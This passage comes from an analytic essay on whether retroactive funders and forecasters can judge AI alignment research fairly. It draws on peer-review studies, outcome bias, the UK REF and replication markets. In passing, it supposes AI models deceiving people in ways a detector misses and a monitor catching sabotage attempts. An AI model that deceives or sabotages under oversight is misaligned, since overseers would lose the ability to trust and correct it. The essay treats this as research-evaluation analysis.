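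Larger trials would spread that cost, and Chen hopes that language models will make unusual projects cheaper to value. Manifund plans to start with pretend-money demonstrations, in which it publishes its estimates of which AI safety funds do the most good so that donors can decide whether to trust its judgement. The demonstrations could improve the estimates, but they can't show whether a funder will pay real money years after a project has finished.

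Using ordinary companies, as Chen prefers, would remove some of the complication. Manifund's users found its auctions and valuations confusing, whereas investors and founders already understand shares. If a large funder later bought shares at a higher price, early backers could sell theirs without waiting for a prize. But many leading AI safety organisations are already non-profits and have no shares to sell, so Manifund has not abandoned certificates.

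A company that sells safety tools to AI developers could repay its investors from sales, but one that publishes its alignment methods for everyone to use has no such income, so its shares will be worth something only if a large retroactive funder eventually pays. One of Chen's readers pointed out that people have little incentive to rely on such a payment unless they are confident it will come. Incorporating the research group establishes who owns the reward, but it doesn't make the funder more likely to keep its promise.

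## Do later judges judge research better?

A retroactive funder who keeps every promise still wastes money if her late verdicts are no better than early ones. There is good evidence that reviewers of new work often fail to foresee its influence, but much less evidence that people judge research well in hindsight.

### What reviewers miss

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, tested its reviewers in 2014. Its chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two independent committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed about the other 43, so each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Committees that chose at random would have rejected about three-quarters.

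Seven years later, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) compared the reviewers' quality scores with each paper's citation count. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That is too small to distinguish from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence traced, out of 1,264, it was 0.22. Reviewers were therefore somewhat better at spotting weak papers than at telling good ones from the best. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

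The reviewers may have been better than the correlation of 0.05 suggests. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) attributes the low figure to the narrow range of scores among accepted papers. These papers all scored highly, and such small differences in score weaken the correlation with citations. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.22 with citations across all submissions. If the conference accepts exactly the top quarter, the correlation among accepted papers would be about 0.11. The measured correlation has a standard error of 0.05, so it is not clearly lower than 0.11.

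Results from later conferences are similar. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) reports correlations between 0.09 and 0.17 for accepted papers at NeurIPS and at ICLR, another large conference. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) looked for papers that changed the course of later work at ICLR between 2017 and 2025, and found that reviewers' scores did not identify them. It cautions that reviewers may be selecting for rigour and immediate contribution instead. When NeurIPS asked its 2014 reviewers whether a paper might have a major impact, their answers had a slightly higher correlation (0.16) than their quality scores.

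A funder may not have to wait to do better than this. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) found that researchers' rankings of their own 2023 ICML submissions were better than review scores at predicting citations over 16 months, so the researchers already knew some of what the reviewers missed.

### Papers that waited decades

In other cases, almost nobody seems to have recognized a paper's importance for a generation. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) examined the citations of 22 million papers published over more than a century to identify "sleeping beauties", papers that attract little attention for years and then suddenly a great deal.

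To measure this, they draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its best year. For each year in between, they take the number by which the paper fell short of the line and divide it by the citations it did receive, or by one if it received none. The sum is the paper's score. If c_t is the number of citations in year t, and m is the best year, the score is

B = Σ [c_0 + (c_m − c_0) × t ÷ m − c_t] ÷ max(1, c_t), summed from t = 0 to t = m

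A paper whose citations rise steadily from 0 to 20 over ten years scores 0, while one with no citations until the tenth year, when it receives 20, scores 90. The highest score in the study was 11,600, for a 1906 chemistry paper whose citations took off in 2002. Citations of Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what statisticians now call principal component analysis also took off in 2002. Among the 15 top-scoring papers, the shortest delay was 46 years, so a panel that counted citations after ten years would have undervalued all of them.

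Ke and colleagues found a gradual range between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties, with no gap, and concluded that late recognition is not an anomaly. Long waits are still unusual. According to *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016), well-cited papers commonly receive most of their credit within three to five years. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) cites an earlier finding that a paper's chance of awakening falls steeply the longer scientists have almost completely ignored it. A funder will therefore learn a lot about most papers by waiting five years instead of one, but extending the wait from ten years to 50 will mainly add information about a few exceptions.

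Citations can also lag behind recognition. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper, which questioned whether quantum mechanics was complete, is among the 15, with an awakening in 1994, but Niels Bohr published a reply to it within months of its appearance.

The choice of judges may matter as much as the date. For about 80 per cent of the thousand top-scoring papers, at least three-quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own discipline. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) measured late recognition for about 850,000 papers, using citations in other papers and citations in patents, and found a correlation of only 0.09 between the two measures. Academics and AI developers looking back on the same alignment research might likewise pick out different work, however long they waited.

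### What hindsight gets wrong

Later judges know how things turned out, and this can distort their view of the original decision. In the first of five experiments in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). In one case, a doctor recommends heart surgery that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. Although the odds were the same in both versions of the case, the students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that it had failed.

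Baron and Hershey repeated the test with gambles, where nobody could suspect the decision-maker of having extra information. Students rated a man's decision to take an 80 per cent chance of $300 over a certain $200. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated it 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also thought better of him for refusing the gamble if it would have lost. A grant committee could therefore get too much credit for rejecting a project that later failed, and too much blame for funding one.

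People judge decisions by their outcomes even when they think they shouldn't. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students in the first experiment whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. The difference in ratings between the endings was roughly 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, larger than in the original, and it again appeared among people who said that outcomes should not count.

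Hindsight bias is a related error in judging probabilities. As Baron and Hershey recount, Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how a story ended overestimate how likely that ending seemed to people who didn't know it. A judge in 2036 who knows that a method failed may therefore believe that any competent reviewer in 2026 should have predicted the failure.

Outcomes are still useful evidence when the judge cannot find out what the decision-maker knew. Suppose a careful funder's projects succeed 20 per cent of the time and a careless funder's 10 per cent. If a judge thinks a particular funder is equally likely to be either, one success raises the chance that the funder is careful to 67 per cent, while one failure lowers it only to 47 per cent. Four successes in ten projects raise it to 89 per cent. A judge can therefore learn much more from a funder's whole portfolio than from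 a single success or failure.

A retroactive funder makes this error if she concludes from a project's failure that the researcher was foolish to try it. She can pay nothing for the failed project without making the error, because she promised to buy results and the investor accepted the risk.

Fame distorts later verdicts too, because scientists tend to cite what others already cite. In a simple model that Ke and colleagues trace to Derek de Solla Price, a paper's chance of receiving the next citation is proportional to the number it already has. If two equally good papers start with one citation each and compete for every later citation on those terms, there is an even chance that, in the long run, one will have at least three times as many as the other. Waiting longer does not remove the effect of early luck. The model is too simple to explain sleeping beauties, but it shows why a later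 judge should not treat a large total as proof of merit. One reader of *Intellectual Prestige Futures* suggested replacing Hanson's historians with a count of the column space that encyclopaedias give each scholar. That would take little work, but it would reward whoever was already famous.

### Influential, correct or a good bet?

When people say that research turned out well, they may mean that others used it, that its claims were right, or that it deserved funding given the evidence available at the time. These judgments can differ for the same piece of work.

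Suppose a team asks for £200,000 in 2026 to build a detector that reads a model's internal signals and warns of deception. Well-informed reviewers give it a 10 per cent chance of working on far more capable systems, in which case it would be worth £4 million. By 2035 every large developer uses it. In 2036 researchers discover that it recognises only the kinds of deception in its training examples, and that newer models have been deceiving people in other ways. The work was highly influential and its central claim was wrong, but it was still a good bet because its expected value was twice its cost.

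A panel that met in 2035 and judged the detector by its number of users would have paid generously for it, even though it was giving developers false confidence. If the detector had worked but no developer had adopted it, the same panel would have paid nothing.

| Question | Evidence a judge needs | What waiting adds |
|---|---|---|
| Was it influential? | Who used the method, and what they would have used otherwise | Time for people to adopt it |
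| Was it correct? | Serious tests on systems capable of defeating it | The systems themselves |
| Was it a good bet when made? | The proposal, its cost and forecasts that people wrote down at the time | Little about a single project, but a record of how often such forecasts came true |

A retroactive funder who wants to pay for safety needs to know whether developers used the method and whether it worked. A grant-maker deciding whether to trust the same reviewers again should care more about whether their choices were good given what they knew at the time. She could avoid outcome bias by giving old proposals to judges who don't know the results, but specialists in 2036 will usually know which methods failed. Forecasts or market prices from 2026 are more useful, because nobody can revise them with hindsight.

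### Would separate panels agree?

Hanson's proposed trial would have separate teams of historians rank the same old works, to measure how much a ranking depends on who makes it. In *Shoulda-Listened Futures* he suggests comparing agreement across subjects, and perhaps repeating the trial after a decade or two to see how much opinions change. If any two teams' rankings correlated at 0.5, the average of four teams' rankings would correlate at 0.8 with the average of another four.

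High agreement would not prove that the historians were right. Cortes and Lawrence note that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. They add that if judges will make mistakes anyway, it may be better for them to make different ones, so that no type of paper always loses. A single retro funder with a blind spot could discourage a whole line of alignment research in a way that several independent funders would not.

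Two American studies from the 1960s give a rough idea of how far retrospective judges can differ, although they examined different inventions. In Project Hindsight, teams working for the Defense Department traced the innovations behind 20 weapon systems and other military equipment. They classed 91 per cent as technology and 9 per cent as science, including only 0.3 per cent from basic research. The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, then commissioned TRACES, a study of civilian innovations such as the contraceptive pill and the video recorder. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), TRACES attributed about 70 per cent of the events it traced to research that scientists did without regard to its use.

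Hindsight looked back only 20 years from each system, while TRACES went back as far as the 1850s. In the TRACES data, 70 per cent of the events in basic research had happened more than 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38 per cent of those in research with a definite application in mind. If 38 per cent of all the non-basic events had been that old, a 20-year limit would have cut basic research's share of the events from 70 to about 53 per cent. That large drop would still leave most of the gap between the studies unexplained.

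Differing definitions may explain some of the rest. As IEEE Technology and Society Magazine notes, TRACES let each team classify events independently, and Hindsight counted an idea only if an engineering application followed. Critics also objected that Hindsight gave every event equal weight, so the transistor counted no more than a minor improvement. Sherwin and Isenson's *Project Hindsight* attributed most of the progress in weapons to the combined effect of many innovations, which makes it hard to value any one of them. A retro funder could avoid some of these disputes by fixing the period, definitions and weights before researchers start.

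### The Research Excellence Framework

The United Kingdom already distributes public money based on retrospective judgements. Its Research Excellence Framework (REF) periodically grades research at UK universities. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (2022) reports that REF 2021 covered 185,594 outputs, mainly journal articles, and 6,781 impact case studies from 157 institutions. The grades direct about £2 billion a year, or £14 billion over the seven years they apply.

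An impact case study describes how research changed something outside universities, such as public policy or health. *Assessing the societal influence of academic research with ChatGPT* (2024) explains that universities support each case study with references to the research and evidence such as testimonials and policy documents. Panels of academics and people who use research then grade its reach and significance from one star to four. *Do altmetrics assess societal impact in a comparable way to case studies?* (2018) reports that a case study in the 2014 exercise could cover up to 20 years of work.

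Case studies made up 25 per cent of the assessment in 2021. If funding had followed that weight exactly, an average case study would have brought its university about £516,000 over seven years. This is a substantial reward for research that proved useful, although it doesn't go to the researcher.

UKRI, the national research funding body, puts the cost of REF 2021 at £471 million in *New Future Research Assessment Programme reports published*. Universities spent £430 million of that preparing their submissions. The 2014 exercise cost £246 million, according to Times Higher Education's *Cost of REF doubled to £471 million for 2021 exercise* (2023). UKRI calculates that the 2021 cost was only 3 to 4 per cent of the money distributed, but Manifund's small trials had far less money over which to spread the cost of judging.

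Researchers know more about how reliable the REF's grades are for publications than for impact. Two experts score each publication separately and then agree on a grade. *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review in the UK REF* (2018) estimated how much reviewers' judgements vary, and concluded that in some fields citation measures agree with reviewers about as well as reviewers agree with one another. For impact, the REF publishes a profile of each department's grades, not the assessors' first scores. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often assessors disagreed about a case study, or whether they disagreed as widely as the ACX judges did about Devansh Mehta's project.

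Universities also choose which case studies to submit, so the panels see mostly successes. A random audit would include unsuccessful research too, and would show how often a department's work succeeds. *Gender and the Production of Research Impact* (2026) points out that the form identifies the researchers behind the original work but not everyone who helped produce the impact.

The next exercise, REF 2029, keeps a 25 per cent weight for engagement and impact. According to Universities UK, which represents the universities, the underlying research no longer has to reach a two-star standard of quality. The old rule required at least some evidence that influential work was also sound. Without it, the impact grade comes closer to measuring influence alone. A fund for alignment research would have reason to adopt such a rule, since a popular but faulty safety method can do harm.

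### Dangers that never appeared

The REF's method suits research whose benefits people can see and document. The only visible result of a successful safety method may be that no accidents happen, and a judge then has to decide whether the method was the reason.

Suppose a method either completely prevents a certain kind of failure or does nothing, and a judge considers the two equally likely. Developers use the method on ten successive generations of models, and none fails in that way. How much the judge should learn from this depends on how often the models would have failed without the method.

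| Chance of failure per generation without the method | Chance of ten clean generations if the method does nothing | Judge's new estimate that the method works |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.4% | 52.5% |
| 10% | 34.9% | 74.1% |
| 30% | 2.8% | 97.3% |

In the top row, the method has a perfect record mainly because almost nothing tested it. A judge who looked only at the record would give the same verdict in all three cases.

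A judge can also make the opposite mistake and conclude from a clean record that the danger was never real. Suppose she is also unsure about the danger, and initially thinks it equally likely that, without the method, models would fail 30 per cent of the time or never fail. After ten clean generations, she should put the chance that there was never any danger at 66 per cent, and the chance that the method prevented a real danger at only 33 per cent. If the method did prevent a real danger, a retro funder who paid in proportion to that estimate would give the researchers a third of what they had earned.

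People had a similar argument about the millennium bug. Before 2000, companies and governments repaired software that stored years as two digits, and few serious failures followed. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, while others concluded that the repairs had been unnecessary.

Both explanations predict further clean generations equally well, so to choose between them the judge needs to know what happens without the method. If some developers never adopted it, she can compare their models with the rest, though careful developers may differ in other ways. Records of near misses would also help. If a monitoring system caught 40 attempts at sabotage and investigators confirmed each one, then the danger was real and the system could detect at least some of it.

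The clearest evidence would come from an experiment in which researchers remove the method from a copy of the model. If the failure appears without the method and disappears when they restore it, they have shown both that the danger is real and that the method prevents it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner made this kind of comparison for known failures in small models. It could be dangerous with a highly capable system, for the reasons Bowkis and colleagues give. A judge in 2036 might be able to run it more safely on a model from 2030, using better tools and stronger containment, but only if the developer had kept the model and the details of its training. A scheme for judging alignment research later would therefore have to pay for an archive from the start.

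Even a convincing experiment would not show how much credit the researchers deserve. If another team would have published the same method six months later, the first team only brought the benefit forward by six months. The judge would have to look for rival projects close to the same result, and those projects' records are as easy to lose as the models.

Waiting a fixed number of years doesn't guarantee that any of this evidence will exist. Judges can rule on whether a method is correct once someone has built a system that could defeat it and capable people have tried hard to make that system do so. This could happen within two years if AI advances quickly, but if progress stalls, a panel that meets after ten years may have little more evidence than the original reviewers had. Investors would find a fixed date easier to price, so a contract could name both the test and a deadline, and return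 any bets if nobody has run the test by then. Judges should also record the most capable system on which anyone tried the method.

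## Can today's forecasters predict the later verdict?

Investors who fund research in the hope of a later reward, and committees that consult a market price, both depend on someone predicting what the judges will decide. Forecasters can do this moderately well when the verdict comes soon and they know how the judges will reach it. There is much less evidence about long waits, partly because a proper test of ten-year forecasts takes at least ten years, as Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, points out.

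### Grades due within weeks

In November 2014, UK universities were waiting for their grades in that year's Research Excellence Framework. Munafo, Pfeiffer and colleagues ran a prediction market on the average grades, from 0 to 4, of 33 chemistry departments (*Using prediction markets to forecast research evaluations*, 2015). They invited doctoral students and researchers from every chemistry department in the country. Only 16 took part, each with points worth £30. Trading closed on 1 December, shortly before the results came out.

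The market's forecasts had a correlation of 0.71 with the actual grades. A survey of the same 16 people, taken before trading began, had a correlation of 0.80, and the departments' grades from the previous exercise, in 2008, had a correlation of 0.84. When Munafo and colleagues compared only the order of the departments, the market, the survey and the 2008 grades predicted it about equally well, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.83.

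The market did come closer than the survey to the grades themselves, though partly by luck. Its formula gave every department an opening forecast of 2.75, and many forecasts stayed near that figure because four or fewer people traded on more than half of the departments. That happened to be close to the weaker departments' grades. But the market forecast only 2.85 for Liverpool, which the official panels graded 3.50, second only to Cambridge.

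Some of the errors may have come from the rules of the exercise. Universities could choose which staff to submit, so a department could raise its average by leaving out its weaker researchers. The more selective departments scored higher than the survey had predicted. A forecaster could therefore judge the chemistry correctly and still get the grade wrong if she had not allowed for universities leaving out staff.

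Critics of the exercise had argued that publication statistics could replace much of it. Times Higher Education's *The (predicted) results for the 2014 REF are in* reported on a paper that compared the 2008 grades with each department's h-index. (A department has an h-index of 50 if 50 of its papers have at least 50 citations each.) The paper claimed a particularly strong correlation in chemistry and biology. Munafo and colleagues compared their market with the 2008 grades. They did not compare it with a citation metric, but a later trial came closer to doing so.

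Jisc's *prediction markets pilot* (2022) describes that trial, in which academics at three universities predicted the grades of 170 publications from their own departments. The researchers had no access to the official grades of individual publications, so they used grades from practice panels that the departments had convened. The six markets were right more than 70 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.48. For one market, the researchers also trained statistical models on publication metrics. The models were about as accurate as the traders and largely agreed with them, which suggests that the traders partly relied on the same metrics.

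### Will the finding replicate?

Researchers have collected more evidence on a narrower question, whether a published experiment will produce its result again when repeated with new participants. Replication projects settle this with a rule, and most have counted a replication as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled the forecasts from four early projects in psychology, economics and other social sciences, covering 103 findings. Traders could read the original paper and the replication plan. They filled in a survey and then traded for 10 to 14 days.

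Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, used almost the same method for classic experiments that students at the University of Hong Kong repeated. They ran the markets in December 2019 and September 2020 and paid the traders in 2020 and 2021. On average, between 40 and 48 people traded on each experiment.

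The largest project began in 2019, when DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, launched SCORE, a programme to test whether people or machines could rate the credibility of published research. According to *Replication Markets* (2020), the Center for Open Science, a non-profit, first extracted the main claims from the papers. Two separate teams then collected forecasts for 3,000 papers. One team used surveys and markets, while the other, repliCATS, had small groups discuss each claim before giving their estimates. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares both sets of forecasts with the results of 37 replications.

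| Project | Findings checked | Markets right | Alternative method right | Same guess every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four early projects, pooled | 103 | 73% | 66% (survey) | 51% |
| Hong Kong replications | 28 | 64% | 64% (survey) | 57% |
| SCORE | 37 | 73% | 68% (group discussion) | about 51% |

The last column shows how often someone would have been right by always predicting the more common outcome. The SCORE figure assumes that the 37 findings replicated as often as those in the whole programme. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports a replication rate of 49 per cent across the programme's 164 papers.

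The traders clearly had some ability to predict which results would replicate, but a simple rule might have done as well. The p-value of a result measures how surprising it would be if there were no real effect, so a lower one is stronger evidence. Chandrashekar and colleagues report that, in the pooled data, 74 per cent of the original results with p-values below 0.005 replicated, against 28 per cent of those with higher ones. Someone who predicted success for the first group and failure for the second would have been right between 72 and 74 per cent of the time. The rule might do worse on new findings, because it was tested on the same data that revealed the pattern.

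Markets also had little advantage over surveys. In the pooled data, the difference in accuracy between markets (73 per cent) and surveys (66 per cent) was not statistically significant, although market prices were significantly closer to the outcomes on average. People always answered the survey before trading, so thinking about their upcoming bets may have improved their answers. Chandrashekar and colleagues doubt that the small gain in accuracy always justifies the extra cost of a market.

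Low prices were much more reliable than high ones. Of the 31 findings that the early markets priced below 50 per cent, only three replicated. Of the 72 they priced higher, 25 failed. Some of those failures may have been real but small effects that the replications in two of the projects missed. A funder would still have had good reason to take a low price seriously.

Traders were too optimistic overall. They expected 63 per cent of the findings in the early projects to replicate, but 49 per cent did. In the Hong Kong markets, they expected 70 per cent to replicate, but 57 per cent did. Forecasts of new experiments show a similar tendency. *Forecasting Social Science* examined 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects between 2020 and 2024, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but their average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger.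 A funder who has seen dozens of outcomes can correct for this kind of optimism by marking every forecast down, but without any outcomes she would not know by how much.

SCORE is also the closest anyone has come so far to a large trial of judging only a sample. Its 37 replications amounted to about 1 per cent of the papers that people had forecast. The two teams tied on another measure. For a random pair of findings, one that replicated and one that did not, each team had a 76 per cent chance of having given the first a higher forecast. Such a small sample cannot show which team was better, since an accuracy of 73 per cent measured on 37 cases has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 300 cases. Even if AISI evaluated all 60 projects in its first cohort, it could measure its forecasters' accuracy only to within about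 11 points.

### Posts one or two years later

The yearly review on the forum LessWrong is closer to the judgement an alignment funder needs, because many of the posts are about alignment and members judge their lasting value. Once posts are at least 12 months old, members can nominate, review and vote on them, and about 50 make the final list. The review of posts from 2024 ended in February 2026, about 14 to 25 months after the posts were published.

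Anyone can bet on the result with play money on Manifold. *the lesswrong team was selling dollars for 86 cents*, a post by one of the traders, explains the system. When a post's score from readers' votes reaches 100, a program opens a market on whether the post will make the top 50. In 2024, 364 posts reached that score, so about 14 per cent of them could make the top 50. Every market opens at 14 per cent.

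The trader made money by looking for markets that nobody had traded in, including those on a fundraising appeal, an April Fools' joke and a notice of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's death. Readers had voted for these posts but did not necessarily want to read them again two years later. Betting against such a post cost 86 units of play money and returned 100 if the post did not make the list. Few people bothered, because even when users could convert their winnings into real money, a correct bet on a new post earned only about ten cents. Accrue's *Manifold Creator* shows five to nine traders on the review markets it lists.

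Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 14 per cent chance happen 14 per cent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. No one seems to have published a calibration test of the review markets alone. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* examines the whole site but leaves out markets with fewer than three traders, which would exclude the neglected review markets the trader was looking for.

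Markets can be well calibrated without helping to tell one post from another. If nobody traded, every post would stay at 14 per cent, about 14 per cent would make the list, and the markets would be almost perfectly calibrated but useless for comparing posts. If traders instead priced 64 of the 364 posts at 50 per cent and the other 300 at 6 per cent, and 32 of the first group and 18 of the second made the list, the prices would be equally well calibrated and far more informative.

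The Brier score captures the difference. It is the average squared gap between each forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. The untouched markets would score 0.118 and the informed ones 0.090. A proper test of the review markets would include their Brier score as well as their calibration, with separate results for the markets that had no human traders.

Even accurate prices would forecast which posts LessWrong's members like to reread, and those are not always the posts that helped researchers most. The trader considered a list of 45 project ideas in interpretability good and useful, but thought it had no chance of making the top 50. If one of those ideas led to an important method, a funder would want to reward the list. Manifold's market *Will "Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024" make the top fifty* at one point gave that survey of the field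 a 24 per cent chance. A funder can learn little from that price about whether the survey helped anyone choose a better project.

### Effects after five or ten years

The economist David Rhys Bernard found a way to test long-range forecasts without a long wait. *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects* (Bernard, 2023) describes seven randomised trials, in which researchers assigned a treatment by lot to measure its effect. The trials had begun years earlier, and results from five to ten years after the start were about to become available. Forecasters could see only earlier results, typically from two years after the start. Predicting a ten-year effect from two-year results therefore meant making an eight-year forecast that Bernard could score within months.

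The project was one of the 2023 ACX mini-grants. According to Astral Codex Ten, the study collected 25,000 forecasts from 1,400 respondents. Experienced forecasters and academics both did better than the public. The forecasters beat the academics on Bernard's preferred measure, which accounts for the whole range of outcomes people considered likely, but the two groups' central estimates did not differ significantly in accuracy.

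All three groups were overconfident. Bernard was also overconfident about recruiting forecasters. He had estimated a 75 per cent chance of recruiting 30 experienced ones if he received funding, but he fell short and spent only $1,100 of his $3,000, enough to pay 11 people at the planned rate.

A later version of the study, which counts 511 individual participants, also compares them with simple benchmarks. Neither the experienced forecasters nor the academics consistently did better than the benchmarks. Giving people forecasting advice or more detail about a trial did not measurably improve their accuracy.

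The most important result for deferred evaluation is that forecasters strongly overestimated how closely long-run effects follow short-run ones. A funder who makes the same mistake may expect too much from a project and may also choose the wrong one. Suppose method A improves a safety score by 20 points on today's models and method B improves it by 10, but there is good theoretical reason to expect B to gain another 5 points on later models. If 30 per cent of an early gain lasts, A will be worth 6 points later and B 8. A forecaster who thinks 80 per cent lasts will expect 16 points from A and 13 from B, and recommend A.

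Statistical methods can also get the link between early and late results wrong. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested a method that estimates late effects from early measurements, using the relationship between the two in other data. Across nine long trials, its estimates were too low on average, which researchers could detect only because they had the late results.

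### Can language models do better?

Language models could make forecasting much cheaper, since a funder can use one to assess a thousand papers without recruiting any traders. The SCORE programme also tested three automated forecasting systems, which developers began building before today's models existed. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that the developers designed the systems to predict what human experts would think of each claim. The systems reproduced the general spread of the experts' judgements to a modest degree, but could not tell findings that replicated from those that did not. A language model that learns to imitate a panel of experts may likewise fail to learn which research is sound.

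More recent entrants have done better. In 2025 the Center for Open Science launched a public competition in which teams train their systems on known replication results and forecast results the organisers have held back. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* covers the first two rounds, with 132 and 130 claims. In the first, the median system had a 53 per cent chance of giving a higher forecast to a finding that replicated than to one that did not, barely better than guessing. No system had a Brier score better than 0.25, which anyone can get by answering 50 per cent every time. In the second round, the median rose to 66 per cent and nearly every system beat 0.25. The median was still below the 76 per cent that both human teams achieved in SCORE, though on different claims.

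The third round moved to research on health behaviour. The Center for Open Science's *predicting replicability challenge round 3 results* suggests that teams may have based their forecasts on the earlier rounds, where the replication rate was about 10 percentage points higher. The evidence is weak because the round covered only 41 claims. But if moving from one set of human studies to another can make forecasts less accurate, moving from today's AI systems to much more capable ones could reduce accuracy even more.

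On more general questions, language models already forecast almost as accurately as human markets. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that chooses its own searches before giving a probability. On one benchmark, it was slightly less accurate than the market consensus, but combining the two forecasts was more accurate than using the market alone, so the system must have added something that traders had missed. A funder could use such a system to make the first trades in a neglected market, instead of leaving every paper at the same opening price.

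Developers often test these systems with a backtest, in which a model forecasts something that has already happened. For example, they might take a replication that finished in 2025 and a model trained on text from before 2024. They would let the model read only articles published before 2024, then compare its forecast with the result. They can score hundreds of forecasts in a day this way, including forecasts many years ahead.

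The backtest works only if the model hasn't already seen the answers. Its training text may extend past the official cutoff date, or a search may return an old article that someone has since updated. Suppose a model can really predict 65 per cent of outcomes but has seen the answers to a fifth of the questions. If it gets all of those right and 65 per cent of the rest, it will score 72 per cent. This would make it look about as accurate as the replication markets, and readers couldn't tell from the score alone that the extra seven points came from answers it had already seen.

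*ai forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* describes a case where later information may have leaked into a test. Developers tested a system on 177 past questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and reported that it did as well as the human crowd. A critic then found informally that the result did not hold for other questions. Commentators suggested that the model's cutoff date was unclear and that Google had given some articles the wrong dates. In another backtest, researchers found leaked information in 1.65 per cent of search results. At that rate, if a model read 50 results for each question and the leaks were scattered at random, more than half of the questions would have at least one leak.

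A backtest of alignment research would be even harder to keep free of hindsight. If a current model were asked which alignment papers from 2016 would matter most in 2026, its training data would probably include ten years of discussion about them. Hiding the authors' names would not help much, because the model could recognise the ideas. A model trained only on text from before 2016 would avoid the problem, but it might forecast worse because it would have far less to learn from. The alternative is to record forecasts now about papers published this year and compare them with later judgments.

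### From replications to systems nobody has built

The record on replications shows how much skill an investor would need. In the early markets, traders priced 47 of the 50 findings that replicated above 50 per cent, along with 25 of the 53 that did not. Suppose traders could sort alignment projects equally well, and 100 of every 1,000 projects succeed. They would favour 94 of the successes and about 425 of the failures, so an investor who backed only their favourites would succeed 18 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for one who chose at random.

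She would then be 1.8 times as good at choosing as a foundation that chose at random. By the earlier calculation, if she requires a return of 10 per cent a year and the foundation earns 5 per cent, she needs to be 1.59 times as good to justify a ten-year wait, so replication-market accuracy would be enough. But if the traders favoured only 70 of the successes and 450 of the failures, her success rate would be about 13.5 per cent, which would justify a five-year wait but not a ten-year one. If the foundation chose better than chance, she would need to be more accurate still.

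Forecasts will probably be worse for alignment research than for replications. People who bet on replications knew the exact procedure and the rule for success, and about half of the findings replicated. Someone who forecasts a 2036 verdict on an alignment method has to predict what kinds of AI system will exist by then, whether any developer will use the method on them, and whether capable people will try hard to defeat it. She must also predict how the judges will weigh these facts. The ACX judges' disagreement over Devansh Mehta's project showed that she could foresee every fact and still get the price wrong.

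A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. A trader's opinion doesn't affect whether a psychology experiment replicates, as long as the people repeating it ignore the market. But if funders and developers follow the prices, a highly rated alignment method will attract more money and users. Judges who reward influence will then confirm the forecast, whether or not the method works. The price can be evidence of safety only if the judges test the method themselves.

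Forecasts could still help identify what will fail, which is what the replication traders predicted most reliably. Many alignment methods may have weaknesses that specialists can already see, and a low market price would give a funder reason to ask about them before paying. Choosing the method that will still work on a much more capable system is harder, and nobody has yet shown that experts, traders or language models can do it better than a simple rule.

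## Can the wait be shortened?

An investor who requires a return of 10 per cent a year will not put $100,000 into a project with a one in five chance of earning $1 million after ten years. Her expected payout would be $200,000, and she could expect $259,374 by investing elsewhere. A funder could promise her more or try to get money to her sooner. To get it to her sooner, the funder must either find someone else to wait or pay for something that people can observe earlier.

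Waiting is hard on organisers too. According to *What happened to impact markets?*, Manifund's founders had nothing to do for six months after the first mini-grants, while the projects ran. They used the time to take up regranting, in which chosen individuals give away a donor's money, and it became a main part of their work.

### Locked-up capital

Traders in a long prediction market face the same difficulty. Suppose a contract pays $1 if judges decide in ten years that a method worked. It costs 60 cents, and a trader thinks the chance is 70 per cent. She can expect to gain 17 per cent over the ten years, or about 1.6 per cent a year. If a savings account pays 4 per cent a year, she won't buy the contract unless it costs less than 47 cents, and she won't bet on failure unless the price of success rises above 80 cents. Between those prices, she has no financial reason to trade, even if she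 thinks the price is wrong.

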